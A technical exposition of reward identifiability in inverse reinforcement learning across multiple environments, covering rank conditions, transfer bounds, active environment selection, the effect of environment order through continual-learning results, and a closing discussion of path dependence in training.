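Suppose the soft-optimal driver takes the coast road on 73% of ordinary mornings. Then $w_s-w_t=1$, which leaves a line of possible weights. If she also takes it on 73% of holidays, then $w_s+w_t=1$. The two lines cross at $(1,0)$, so she likes scenery and doesn't mind traffic. If she had taken the highway on 73% of holidays instead, the lines would cross at $(0,-1)$.

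The same reasoning works for any collection of environments in which the agent has the same reward. Each environment gives a feasible reward set, and the true reward lies in the intersection of these sets. Adding an environment can shrink the intersection or leave it unchanged. How fast it shrinks depends on the behavioural model, because demonstrations from a perfectly optimal agent add inequalities, while those from a soft-optimal agent add equations. For example, if we removed A from the three-state example, a perfectly optimal agent's behaviour would show whether it prefers B or C, but not by how much.

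### Joint equations for two environments

In a single environment, a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to a free function $v$ of the state. Now let the same reward produce policy $\pi_1$ in an environment with transition probabilities $T_1$ and discount factor $\gamma_1$, and $\pi_2$ in an environment with $T_2$ and $\gamma_2$. Both formulas must give the same $r(s,a)$:

$$\log\pi_1(a|s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'|s,a)v_1(s')=\log\pi_2(a|s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'|s,a)v_2(s').$$

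The observer knows everything here except $v_1$ and $v_2$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy.

Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if together they leave only constants undetermined. They prove that for such a pair, the reward consistent with both policies either does not exist or is identifiable up to a constant. The environments may differ in transitions, discount factors, or both.

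Soft optimality can be tested with demonstrations from two environments because there may be no reward that explains both policies. With unrestricted rewards, data from a single environment can never contradict soft optimality. If two environments are value-distinguishing, however, their policies must satisfy $n(k-2)+1$ equations to share a reward. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 301 equations, and a pair of policies that violates any one of them cannot come from soft-optimal agents with a common reward.

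### The two-state example with a jammed door

In the two-state example, an all-equal reward and the reward for $v=(2,0)$ both explained the agent's coin-toss behaviour. The second reward is 1 higher for leaving A than for staying there, and 1 lower for leaving B than for staying there.

Suppose that in a second environment, the door jams on A's side. "Go" now fails in A, so both actions leave the agent there, while B works as before. An agent with the all-equal reward still chooses at random. For an agent with the rival reward, both actions in A now lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards matter. The reward for "go" is 1 higher than the reward for "stay", so the agent chooses "go" with probability $e/(1+e)\approx 0.731$. The choice probabilities in A therefore distinguish the two rewards.

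To see that this also rules out every other rival, write the first environment's rewards in terms of its free values:

$$r(A,\text{stay})=-0.693+0.5\,v(A),\qquad r(A,\text{go})=-0.693+v(A)-0.5\,v(B).$$

In the second environment, the difference between these two rewards equals the log of the ratio between the two action probabilities in A. Therefore

$$0.5\,\big(v(A)-v(B)\big)=\log\frac{\pi_2(\text{go}|A)}{\pi_2(\text{stay}|A)}.$$

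If the agent chooses at random, the right side is 0, so $v(A)=v(B)=c$ and all four rewards equal $-0.693+0.5c$, where $c$ can be any constant. If it chooses "go" 73.1% of the time, the right side is 1, so $v(A)=v(B)+2$, and the rewards are those for $v=(2,0)$ plus an arbitrary constant.

A different discount factor would also have worked. With the door open and the rival reward, an agent that considers only immediate reward ($\gamma=0$) would act as if every decision were the last before a deadline, rather than choosing at random.

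Changing only the start state, by contrast, adds nothing if the observer already knows the full policy. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, so the second environment gives the same equations as the first. A new start state helps only if the observer works from recorded demonstrations and the new runs reach states that the earlier ones missed.

### A rank condition

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is awkward to check because it refers to all possible functions of the state. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent calculation. For each environment $i$, let $M_i$ be the matrix that turns a function $v$ into the shaping terms $v(s)-\gamma_i\sum_{s'}T_i(s'|s,a)v(s')$. It has one row for each state and action and one column for each state.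 The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,M_1\;\;M_2\,]=2n-1.$$

With the rows in the order A-stay, B-stay, A-go, B-go, the two-state example gives

$$[\,M_1\;\;M_2\,]=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0.5&0\\0&0.5&0&0.5\\1&-0.5&0.5&0\\-0.5&1&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 3, as required. If the second environment differs only in its start state, then $M_2=M_1$ and the rank is 2. For three environments, a similar block matrix must have rank $3n-1$.

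The condition seems easy to meet when nothing constrains the transitions. Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed in how likely the agent's moves were to go astray.

If the environments differ only in their discount factor, the condition for identifying the reward depends on how much the actions differ in their effects. Rolland and colleagues show that this condition is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single environment. The example of the commuter who alternates between flats and offices meets neither condition. Adding one number to the reward of both flats and another to the reward of both offices changes none of her choices, however patient she is. Watching a patient commuter and an impatient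 one therefore won't reveal whether they would rather be at home or at work.

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments the demonstrations come from. An *exogenous* variable is a part of the state that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes one, the reward is never identifiable up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. Suppose the driver's state includes the weather. She may love sunshine, but neither road brings it, so a bonus for sunny days doesn't affect her decisions. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather stays outside her control, but a system that used the learned reward to choose her holiday destination would have no basis for preferring a sunny one.

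Restricting the reward can remove this kind of ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues study a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates by itself. The model has 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799, but two versions with different amounts of fluctuation give a rank of only 552. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment. With only three unknown weights, the two versions determine the reward exactly. No constant remains free because no combination of the three features has the same value in every state and action. The result depends on having the right features, which economists can justify better for a firm's profits than for a person's motives.

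### Transfer without full identification

Often the user only wants to know what to do in one new environment, which requires less than the full reward. Let $U_i$ be the set of all shaping terms for environment $i$, that is, everything $M_i$ can produce. The rewards consistent with environments 1 and 2 differ from the true one by members of both $U_1$ and $U_2$. Such an error leaves soft-optimal behaviour in environment 3 unchanged exactly when it also belongs to $U_3$. So every reward that fits the first two environments gives the right policy in the third if and only if

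$$U_1\cap U_2\subseteq U_3.$$

Rolland and colleagues state this as another equation between ranks. It means that the demonstrations transfer if the observer would learn nothing new about the agent's reward by watching it act in the third environment.

The firm passes this test. Its unrestricted reward is not identifiable, but demonstrations from the two versions with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 are enough to predict its behaviour when the shocks have size 0.6. In a grid with 100 cells and four wind directions, demonstrations under four different wind patterns were enough to predict the optimal policy under any other pattern. The learned reward still differed from the true one, but only in ways that depended on the wind, which the agent couldn't influence in the new environment either.

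A similar result holds for discount factors. If one action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions, demonstrations at two discount factors determine behaviour at every other discount factor. An action that keeps the agent in its current state has this property because its transition matrix is the identity.

### Transfer from a single environment

A reward learned from demonstrations in only one environment is not generally guaranteed to transfer exactly to another. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) distinguish two sources of this problem for rewards that may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. One is potential shaping, which depends on the discount factor. A change of reward that doesn't affect the demonstrations at $\gamma=0.5$ generally does affect them at another value, as in the example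 of the agent with $\gamma=0$. The other, which they call *S'-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same, so it depends on the transition probabilities.

For example, suppose a door opens on 90% of attempts. If we add 2.25 to the reward for a failed attempt and subtract 0.25 from the reward for a successful one, the average reward per attempt doesn't change, since $0.1\times2.25-0.9\times0.25=0$. No observer of this environment could detect the difference. If the door later opens on only 50% of attempts, the altered reward overvalues each attempt by 1 on average.

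*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for any true reward, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any values we choose for the state-action pairs whose transitions differ, some other reward assigns those values and is indistinguishable from the true reward in training. The error can therefore be arbitrarily large, and behaviour in one environment cannot guarantee that an inferred reward will transfer to different dynamics.

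However, errors can be arbitrarily large only if rewards can be too. If the door's success rate drops only from 90% to 89%, an error of 1 requires a bonus of 90 for failure and a penalty of 10 for success. An observer who knows that rewards are much smaller can rule out an error that large, so a reward should transfer approximately to a nearly identical environment.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for soft-optimal agents whose rewards depend on states and actions. They compare two environments by the angles between $U_1$ and $U_2$. These *principal angles* generalise the angle between two planes. If the observer knows the policy in the first environment perfectly, the loss in the second is at most

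$$\frac{2D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}}{\eta},$$

where $D$ is the largest possible distance between two candidate rewards, $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle and $\eta$ is a constant that depends on the entropy bonus. Similar transition probabilities make the angle small, but the bound on its sine includes the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. That factor is 9 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 99 at $\gamma=0.99$, so for an agent that plans far ahead, "nearly the same" has to be very near indeed.

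### When two environments are too similar

Two environments can satisfy the rank condition and still be too similar to be useful for learning the reward, because the condition is a yes-or-no test that assumes perfect knowledge of both policies.

If "go" fails in A only 1% of the time, the two-state example still passes the rank test. But the agent would now choose "go" in A about 50.2% of the time under the rival reward, compared with 50% under the all-equal reward. An observer would need to see more than a quarter of a million choices in A for this difference to reach two standard errors.

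Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more extreme example, in which the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one. The agent earns 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes, so its behaviour fits the opposite reward perfectly. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect, so its behaviour fits the opposite reward almost perfectly. The two environments pass the rank test however slight that effect is. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in state 1 or leave. It leaves 34% of the time with the true reward and 64% of the time with the opposite reward.

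Their theorem for two environments therefore uses an angle instead of a rank. The smallest principal angle is always zero because constants belong to both sets. The second-smallest, $\theta_2$, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If both demonstrators come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in *any* environment is at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

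where $\sigma$ is a second constant, which depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

The theorem is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting losses. For two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards no larger than the entropy weight, the product of two of the factors in $\sigma$ is about $2\times10^{12}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are worst-case constants and tighter ones may exist. In their simulations, one demonstrator acted in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a calm grid with rearranged controls.

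### Letting the learner choose the environments

The results so far take the environments as given. Amin and Singh ask how few environments a learner needs if it can choose them. They assume that the agent is perfectly optimal and that its reward depends only on the state, so each choice reveals only which of two options is at least as good as the other. In their first setting, the experimenter can set every transition probability at will but can't pay the agent or ask it questions.

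The procedure has two stages. The first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. The agent likes the state it chooses at least as much as the other. One environment contains all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates.

The second stage measures the reward of every other state relative to the best and worst states. In each state $s$, one action keeps the agent there for good. The other is a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state with probability $1-\alpha$. If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the gamble has an expected reward of $1-\alpha$ per step. Suppose the true reward of $s$ is 0.3. At $\alpha=0.5$ the agent takes the gamble, so the reward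 is at most 0.5. At $\alpha=0.75$ the agent stays in $s$, so the reward is at least 0.25. Each new environment halves the remaining interval for all states at once.

With $d$ states, the procedure finds every reward to within $\varepsilon$, after standardising the scale, in $O(\log(d/\varepsilon))$ environments. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, it needs about 21 environments, with seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. Two environments can be enough for a soft-optimal agent, because its choice probabilities directly show the sizes of its preferences.

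Few experimenters have this much control. In Amin and Singh's second setting, the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, such as all the mazes made by adding walls to a grid. A greedy algorithm picks the environment that would remove the most from the feasible set even if the agent responded in the least informative way. If the best strategy could remove a volume $V^*$ with $n$ environments, the greedy algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of that volume using $n\ln(V^*/\varepsilon)$ environments. This guarantee only compares the algorithm with the best strategy for the same list, so if no maze on the list distinguishes two rewards, neither strategy will.

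### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) also lets part of the reward vary between tasks. A person has the same private reward $\theta$ in every task, such as a concern for safety or courtesy. Each task adds its own known reward $R$, such as a payment for parking the car, and the person acts optimally for $\theta+R$.

If the learner chooses the tasks, it can keep the transitions fixed and vary only the added reward $R$. In each state, the person can remain there or move to a reference state whose total reward is 0. They remain if $\theta(s)+R(s)$ is positive and leave if it is negative, so the learner can adjust $R(s)$ to find the value at which they are indifferent. This binary search runs in all states at once and finds $\theta$ to within $\varepsilon$ after $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ demonstrations. Because $R$ is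 in known units, it also fixes the scale of $\theta$, which no choice of transitions can do for a perfectly optimal agent.

In the other version, the learner doesn't choose the tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and if that policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the right behaviour. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most $O(d^2\log(d/\varepsilon))$ mistakes, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward parameters, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

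The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. When it makes a mistake, the person's policy beats the proposed one under the true reward, although the central reward ranked them the other way. This rules out the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of the centre. The algorithm then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, which reduces the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$, or at least 4.4% per mistake when $d=10$. A mistake counts only if the proposed policy falls short of the person's by more than $\varepsilon$ under the true reward, so a small region around the true reward is never removed and the mistakes must eventually stop.

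The second guarantee limits the number of mistakes the learner makes, but it does not ensure that the learner identifies $\theta$. If every task is the same, the learner copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes and never finds out what the person would do in other tasks. The guarantee also requires a person to evaluate every proposed policy and demonstrate the right behaviour after each mistake. Without that supervision, the learner never corrects its candidate rewards, and the number of mistakes has no limit.

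### Choosing environments with noisy demonstrations

For soft-optimal demonstrators, a learner can choose environments by how much information each one provides about the reward. The driver shows how this works. On ordinary mornings, the information about $(w_s,w_t)$ was approximately the first matrix below. On holidays, when her choice depends on the sum of the weights, it is the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.2\\-0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

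Each matrix on the left has a one-dimensional null space, but their sum is invertible. After demonstrations from 100 ordinary mornings and one holiday, a demonstration from another holiday is far more informative about the reward than one from another ordinary morning.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then collects demonstrations in whichever environment offers the most information along the directions where that estimate is least certain. After $n$ rounds, the worst loss across the available environments is about proportional to $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, although the opening phase gets longer with each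 added environment. In environments outside the list, the loss falls at the same rate but may level off above zero, because some rewards may affect behaviour only there.

Other people can also be part of the environment. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) consider a leader, such as a ranger patrol, who commits to a strategy and then observes how a follower, such as a poacher, responds. They construct a game in which a leader who keeps to one fixed strategy cannot reliably bring the loss below a certain level, even with unlimited observations. A leader who varies the strategy to draw out informative responses can make the loss shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ observations, again apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

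### One reward, known dynamics and a known behavioural model

All the identification theorems above assume that the reward stays the same across environments. This assumption can fail even when the goal stays the same, because the reward for an action can change. Suppose the two-state agent receives a reward of 1 each time it arrives in B from A, and 0 otherwise. Then "go" in A gives a reward of 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is jammed.

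An observer who assumes a fixed reward for each state and action can solve the joint equations for this agent, and the solution fits both policies perfectly. Up to a constant, the inferred reward is 0 for both actions in A, 1 for staying in B and 2 for leaving B. The example has one spare equation, but the agent's behaviour happens to satisfy it, so the fit doesn't reveal that the assumption is wrong. If the door jams on B's side, the inferred reward predicts that the agent in B will press "go" 73% of the time, while the real agent chooses at random. A reward that depends on the next state would describe this agent correctly, but would also add more unknowns and the ambiguity of S'-redistribution.

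The theorems for fixed pairs of environments also assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, but small errors in them are manageable. Rolland and colleagues show that the true environments pass the rank test if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in each action's transition matrix. In the jammed-door example, that singular value is about 0.30, so any $\varepsilon$ below 0.30 is small enough.

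The problem is more serious if it is the demonstrator who doesn't know the transitions. An agent with the rival reward who hasn't noticed that the door is jammed keeps choosing at random in A, as it did when the door worked. The observer, who knows the door is jammed, concludes that all four rewards are equal. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single person in a changing environment could stand in for several demonstrators, provided the person adapts to the changes.

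Finally, the observer needs the right behavioural model in every environment. Suppose the driver, whose true weights are $(1,0)$, is more distracted on holidays, so that her entropy weight is 2 instead of 1. She then takes the coast road on 62% of holidays instead of 73%. An observer who assumes a weight of 1 throughout infers that $w_s+w_t=0.5$, arrives at $(0.75,-0.25)$, and wrongly concludes that she dislikes traffic.

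Rolland and colleagues extend their results from the entropy bonus to any strongly convex alternative, although the observer must still know which one applies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow demonstrators who are not quite optimal, which adds an error term, and Villin and colleagues show that this extra error is proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short. These guarantees are reassuring when demonstrators depart only slightly from the model, but people may depart from it substantially. Skalse and Abate point out that human data differ observably from data generated by the standard models.

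## Proofs and worked examples on the order of environments

The theorems about several environments treat them as a set, so their results don't depend on order. Order can still matter in practice because many algorithms keep one working reward and adjust it as demonstrations arrive.

### Learners for which order makes no difference

The order of environments cannot affect a learner that keeps the whole feasible reward set, because the same rewards fit all the environments in any sequence. For the soft-optimal driver, the lines from ordinary mornings and holidays cross at $(1,0)$ whichever we draw first.

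A Bayesian learner also ends with the same beliefs in any order, because its posterior is a product:

$$P(r\,|\,D_1,D_2)\;\propto\;P(r)\,P(D_1|r)\,P(D_2|r).$$

Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the driver being a scenery-lover or a traffic-hater, then sees her take the coast road on one ordinary morning and one holiday. On the ordinary morning, she takes it with probability 0.73 under both hypotheses. On the holiday, she takes it with probability 0.73 if she loves scenery and 0.27 if she hates traffic, so the final odds are 2.7 to 1 for the scenery-lover. If the holiday comes first, the learner reaches those odds after one demonstration. Otherwise it stays at even odds until the second. The order doesn't change the final odds, but it affects how soon the learner reaches them, which matters if it has to act in the meantime.

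Batch methods fit all the demonstrations at once, usually by minimising the total error over all environments. The order of the environments does not affect this total, so if only one reward minimises it, the learned reward does not depend on the order either. If several rewards minimise it, the algorithm's tie-breaking rule picks one, and that rule may depend on the order.

The order of environments can matter again when an algorithm approximates the set of surviving rewards. The ellipsoid algorithm of Amin, Jiang and Singh, for example, stores an ellipsoid instead of the exact set. Each new ellipsoid lets some excluded rewards back in, and which ones depends on the sequence of mistakes.

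These arguments also take the demonstrations as given. If the driver gets tired or changes her habits, the order in which *she* meets the environments affects the data.

Order can also carry information if a teacher chose it. Suppose a learner knows that a teacher opens with a holiday 80% of the time when the driver loves scenery, and 20% of the time when she hates traffic. Seeing a holiday first then multiplies the odds that she loves scenery rather than hates traffic by four, before the learner sees which road she took. Sheller and Shafto (2024), in *The Alignment Problem in Curriculum Learning*, study learners that consider why the teacher picked each example. These learners still follow Bayes' rule, but they compute the likelihood of the whole ordered sequence, so reversing the sequence changes the evidence.

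### Two constraints in two orders

In this example, the learner keeps only its current reward, which has two weights, $x$ for each scenic mile and $y$ for each quiet mile. The driver is perfectly optimal, so each of her choices gives an inequality in these weights. In one environment, she prefers a road with a scenic mile to one without. In the other, she prefers a road with a scenic mile and a quiet mile to one with neither. To rule out the all-zero reward, the learner requires the road she chooses to have a reward at least 1 higher for every mile of difference, which gives $x\ge1$ in the first environment and $x+y\ge2$ in the second.

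The learner starts with weights $(0,0)$. If the current constraint holds, the learner keeps its weights. Otherwise, it moves them to the nearest point where the constraint holds.

| Order | After the first environment | After the second environment | Scenery to quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x\ge1$, then $x+y\ge2$ | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 to 1 |
| $x+y\ge2$, then $x\ge1$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 to 1 |

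In the first row, the sum is still 1 too low after the first environment, and the shortest correction adds 0.5 to each weight. This raises $x$ above what either constraint requires, and it stays there because a larger $x$ still satisfies both inequalities. In the second row, the first move satisfies both constraints, so the learner stops.

Both results fit all the data, so showing the learner the same environments again changes neither, but they can lead to different choices in a new environment. Suppose an agent must choose between a road with one scenic mile and a road with two quiet miles. An agent with weights $(1.5,0.5)$ takes the scenic road, which it values at 1.5, against 1 for the quiet road. An agent with weights $(1,1)$ takes the quiet road, which it values at 2, against 1 for the scenic road. If $(1,1)$ is the true reward, an agent that learned $(1.5,0.5)$ incurs a regret of 1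 on this choice, and no test on the original environments would have detected the error.

The nearest-point rule corresponds to some established training methods. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) studies it as a model of continual learning, in which a system trains on one task at a time without access to earlier data. The paper considers a linear classifier that fits each task fully, with a penalty for moving its weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the direction of the weights approaches that of the nearest-point learner's weights. With one example per task, the rule is the Passive-Aggressive algorithm, an established online method. In that case, ordinary gradient training also reproduces the rule if training on each example stops at a fixed low error.

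These results concern classifiers, but they apply to reward learning when the reward is a weighted sum of features and each demonstration puts a linear constraint on the weights. Ng and Russell's optimality condition has this form.

Evron and colleagues also show that, whatever the order, the learner's weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that satisfies every constraint. If the learner's vector also satisfies every constraint, a short geometric argument shows that the angle between the two is at most 60 degrees. In the example, the learner's vector has length 1.58, the shortest solution, $(1,1)$, has length 1.41, and the angle between them is 27 degrees. The 60-degree limit is loose, since turning $(1,1)$ that far makes one of its weights negative.

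### Equations instead of inequalities

Now suppose the two environments give the equations $x=1$ and $x+y=2$. Starting with $x=1$, the learner moves to $(1,0)$ and then $(1.5,0.5)$ as before. On the second pass, it moves to $(1,0.5)$ and then $(1.25,0.75)$, and it continues towards $(1,1)$. Starting with $x+y=2$, it reaches $(1,1)$ in one move and stays there.

Mathematicians call this procedure cyclic projection. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) shows how fast it converges in the worst case for two tasks. Each projection after the first multiplies the bound on the squared distance to the limit by $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the smallest non-zero angle between the tasks. The angle here is 45 degrees, so each of these projections halves the squared distance.

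The limit is the same in any order even if the equations have many joint solutions. Suppose the reward has a third weight $z$, for hills, and neither environment involves hills. The learner never changes $z$, so it ends at $(1,1,0)$ if it starts at $(0,0,0)$, and at $(1,1,5)$ if it starts at $(0,0,5)$. In general, joint solutions differ only in directions that affect none of the equations, and the learner never moves in those directions. It therefore always reaches the joint solution closest to where it started.

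The behavioural model also determines whether a patient nearest-point learner is sensitive to order, because perfectly optimal demonstrators give inequalities and soft-optimal ones give equations. The soft-optimal driver is an especially easy case, since its two equations define perpendicular lines and one pass is enough. From $(0,0)$, ordinary mornings move the weights to $(0.5,-0.5)$ and holidays then move them to $(1,0)$. In the opposite order, the weights go through $(0.5,0.5)$ and also end at $(1,0)$.

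This argument requires the equations to have a common solution, which is rare with finite samples. If a third kind of morning gives a slightly inconsistent equation, the nearest-point learner never converges, and it always fits the most recent environment exactly. Learning in small steps is safer. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, show that if no weights classify all the tasks correctly, a classifier trained on them in repeated cycles converges to the unique minimum of the joint error.

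### Removing the effect of order

Storing all the inequalities and returning the solution with the smallest norm gives the same answer whatever order they arrive in. For $x\ge1$ and $x+y\ge2$, that answer is $(1,1)$.

Jung and colleagues found that a learner can approach the same direction without storing anything. Their classifier takes a fixed number of gradient steps on each task before moving to the next, and the tasks recur in a cycle or at random. If some weights classify every task correctly, the classifier's direction converges to the one that separates all the data by the widest margin, which in the two-constraint example is $(1,1)$. (The example violates one technical condition of the theorem, which they expect to be unnecessary.)

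The nearest-point learner stops moving once the constraints hold, but the logistic error that Jung and colleagues use never reaches zero, so every pass pushes the weights further outwards and the early moves make up a slowly shrinking share of the total. After $t$ rounds, the weights are $\ln t$ times the widest-margin solution plus a remainder that stays bounded but need not shrink. The error in direction can therefore fall as slowly as $1/\ln t$, and halving it may require squaring the number of rounds, for example from a thousand to a million. An early effect of environment order could easily outlast a realistic training run.

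### Stopping early and forgetting

When training stops early, order affects even learners that would eventually have converged to the same point. After one pass through the equations $x=1$ and $x+y=2$, the nearest-point learner is at $(1.5,0.5)$ if $x=1$ came first and at $(1,1)$ if $x+y=2$ came first. If it moves only halfway towards each constraint, it ends at $(0.875,0.375)$ or $(0.75,0.5)$, respectively.

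The point $(1.5,0.5)$ no longer satisfies $x=1$. Continual-learning researchers call this *forgetting*, because training on a later task has spoiled the fit to an earlier one. When a reward learner forgets, its reward no longer explains the demonstrations from some earlier environment. An experimenter who still has those demonstrations can detect this by checking whether the reward fits them. The inequality example is more troubling because both of its answers pass every such check.

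Evron and colleagues' regression paper shows that a learner trained on two tasks forgets nothing, whatever the correct answers are, exactly when every angle between the tasks is 0 or 90 degrees. After one pass, forgetting can be worst at 45 degrees, the angle in the example. After many passes, small angles are worst, because nearly identical tasks move the learner very little each time.

With more tasks, Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which the average error on earlier tasks after a single pass approaches its maximum as the sequence gets longer, even though one set of weights solves every task. Each task closely resembles the one before it, so the learner takes small steps and stays far from the joint solution, while the last task is almost at right angles to most of the others. This is a worst case, but it is a concern for curricula that also move gradually from each environment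 to a similar one.

Repeating the tasks solves the forgetting problem, and in the worst case a random order works better than a fixed cycle. For a collection of 128 tasks designed to be hard for cycles, Evron and colleagues' formulas imply forgetting of about 0.01 after 25,000 steps in a cycle, where 1 is complete forgetting. In random order, expected forgetting is at most 0.0004. Their bound for random order grows with the number of weights, and *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) gives the first one that doesn't.

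### Neural networks

For linear rewards, the weights that satisfy a constraint form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Neural networks usually lack this property, and the guarantees for repeated passes then no longer hold. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a broad class of networks still follows the nearest-point rule when trained on one task at a time with a vanishing penalty for moving. However, the nearest point may not be unique. In one of the paper's small examples, the constraint is $\max(0,2w_1)+\max(0,2w_2)\ge1$. From $(-1,-1)$, the points $(0.5,-1)$ and $(-1,0.5)$ are equally close, and a tiny difference in earlier training would decide which one the network moves to.

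They also construct two tasks that a four-parameter model can solve jointly but never learns one at a time. The model gives each feature $i$ the weight $u_i^2-v_i^2$. Leaving out some tiny adjustments, the constraints on the feature weights $a$ and $b$ are

$$\tfrac19a+b\ge1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac19a-b\ge1.$$

The joint solution with the smallest weights is $a=9$, $b=0$. Starting from zero, however, the smallest weight change that satisfies the first constraint sets $b=1$, and the smallest further change that satisfies the second sets $b=-1$. The model alternates between these two solutions forever and never uses $a$. No ordering or amount of repetition helps, so the failure comes from learning the tasks sequentially. The order still determines the final answer, because the sign of $b$ depends on which task came last. If $b$ were the weight on a feature in a learned reward, the agent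 would seek or avoid that feature depending on the last environment in its training.

Schliserman and colleagues prove that a smooth network that starts close enough to a joint solution, meaning one that fits every task, converges to the set of joint solutions under both cyclic and random task orders. They suggest that large pretrained models may often start this close, because such models already make few errors on many new tasks. The theorem does not guarantee that different orders lead to the same solution, so it leaves open how a learned reward would transfer.

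### Choosing the next environment from current errors

An experimenter can also choose the order during training, based on the learner's current errors. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a greedy rule that always picks the task that would move the weights furthest. By Pythagoras' theorem, each projection reduces the squared distance to a solution shared by all the tasks by the square of the step length, so the longest step makes the most immediate progress. From $(0,0)$, the equation $x+y=2$ is 1.41 away and $x=1$ is 1 away, so the greedy rule picks $x+y=2$ and reaches $(1,1)$, which solves both equations, in one step.

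In experiments on random regression problems and on image classification with a linear model on top of a fixed network, greedy orders reduced the average error faster than random ones. However, for some specially constructed collections of tasks, a single greedy pass leaves an error that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of tasks grows. Single random passes avoid this problem. If the greedy rule may return to earlier tasks, the error after $k$ steps falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt[3]{k}$, up to a constant.

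When repeated, all these orders lead to the same limit, because the equations and the starting point determine it. The greedy rule affects only the speed of convergence. Amin and Singh's learner, by contrast, also selects which environments it sees.

### The debate over path dependence

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, call a training process *path-dependent* if its details strongly affect how the finished model behaves, especially outside its training data. They disagree about how path-dependent the training of large neural networks is.

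If path dependence is high, what a network learns early tends to stay and leaves nothing for later features to explain. Repeated training runs would then produce different models. Inspecting a model halfway through training would reveal a lot about its final form, and a little well-chosen early training could shape its goals. If path dependence is low, runs with different random starts produce similar models, and better mechanisms replace early ones late in training. Researchers could then predict the result from a general tendency of training, such as a preference for simple solutions, but a reassuring inspection halfway through would be much weaker evidence about the finished model.

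The two views have different implications for learning rewards. Suppose a designer has some environments in which only the intended reward fits and others in which a rival fits equally well. If path dependence is high, starting with the environments that exclude the rival should help, because the learner would already have acquired the intended reward before reaching the ambiguous ones. If path dependence is low, the order makes no difference, and the designer should instead look for more environments that can be used to distinguish the rewards.

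The informal evidence on path dependence is mixed. Language models of many sizes develop the same copying mechanism at about the same stage of training, which suggests low path dependence. But in another experiment, a small network trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights, then continued without it. At least 5,000 steps later, its decision boundary still differed from that of a network that never had the penalty.

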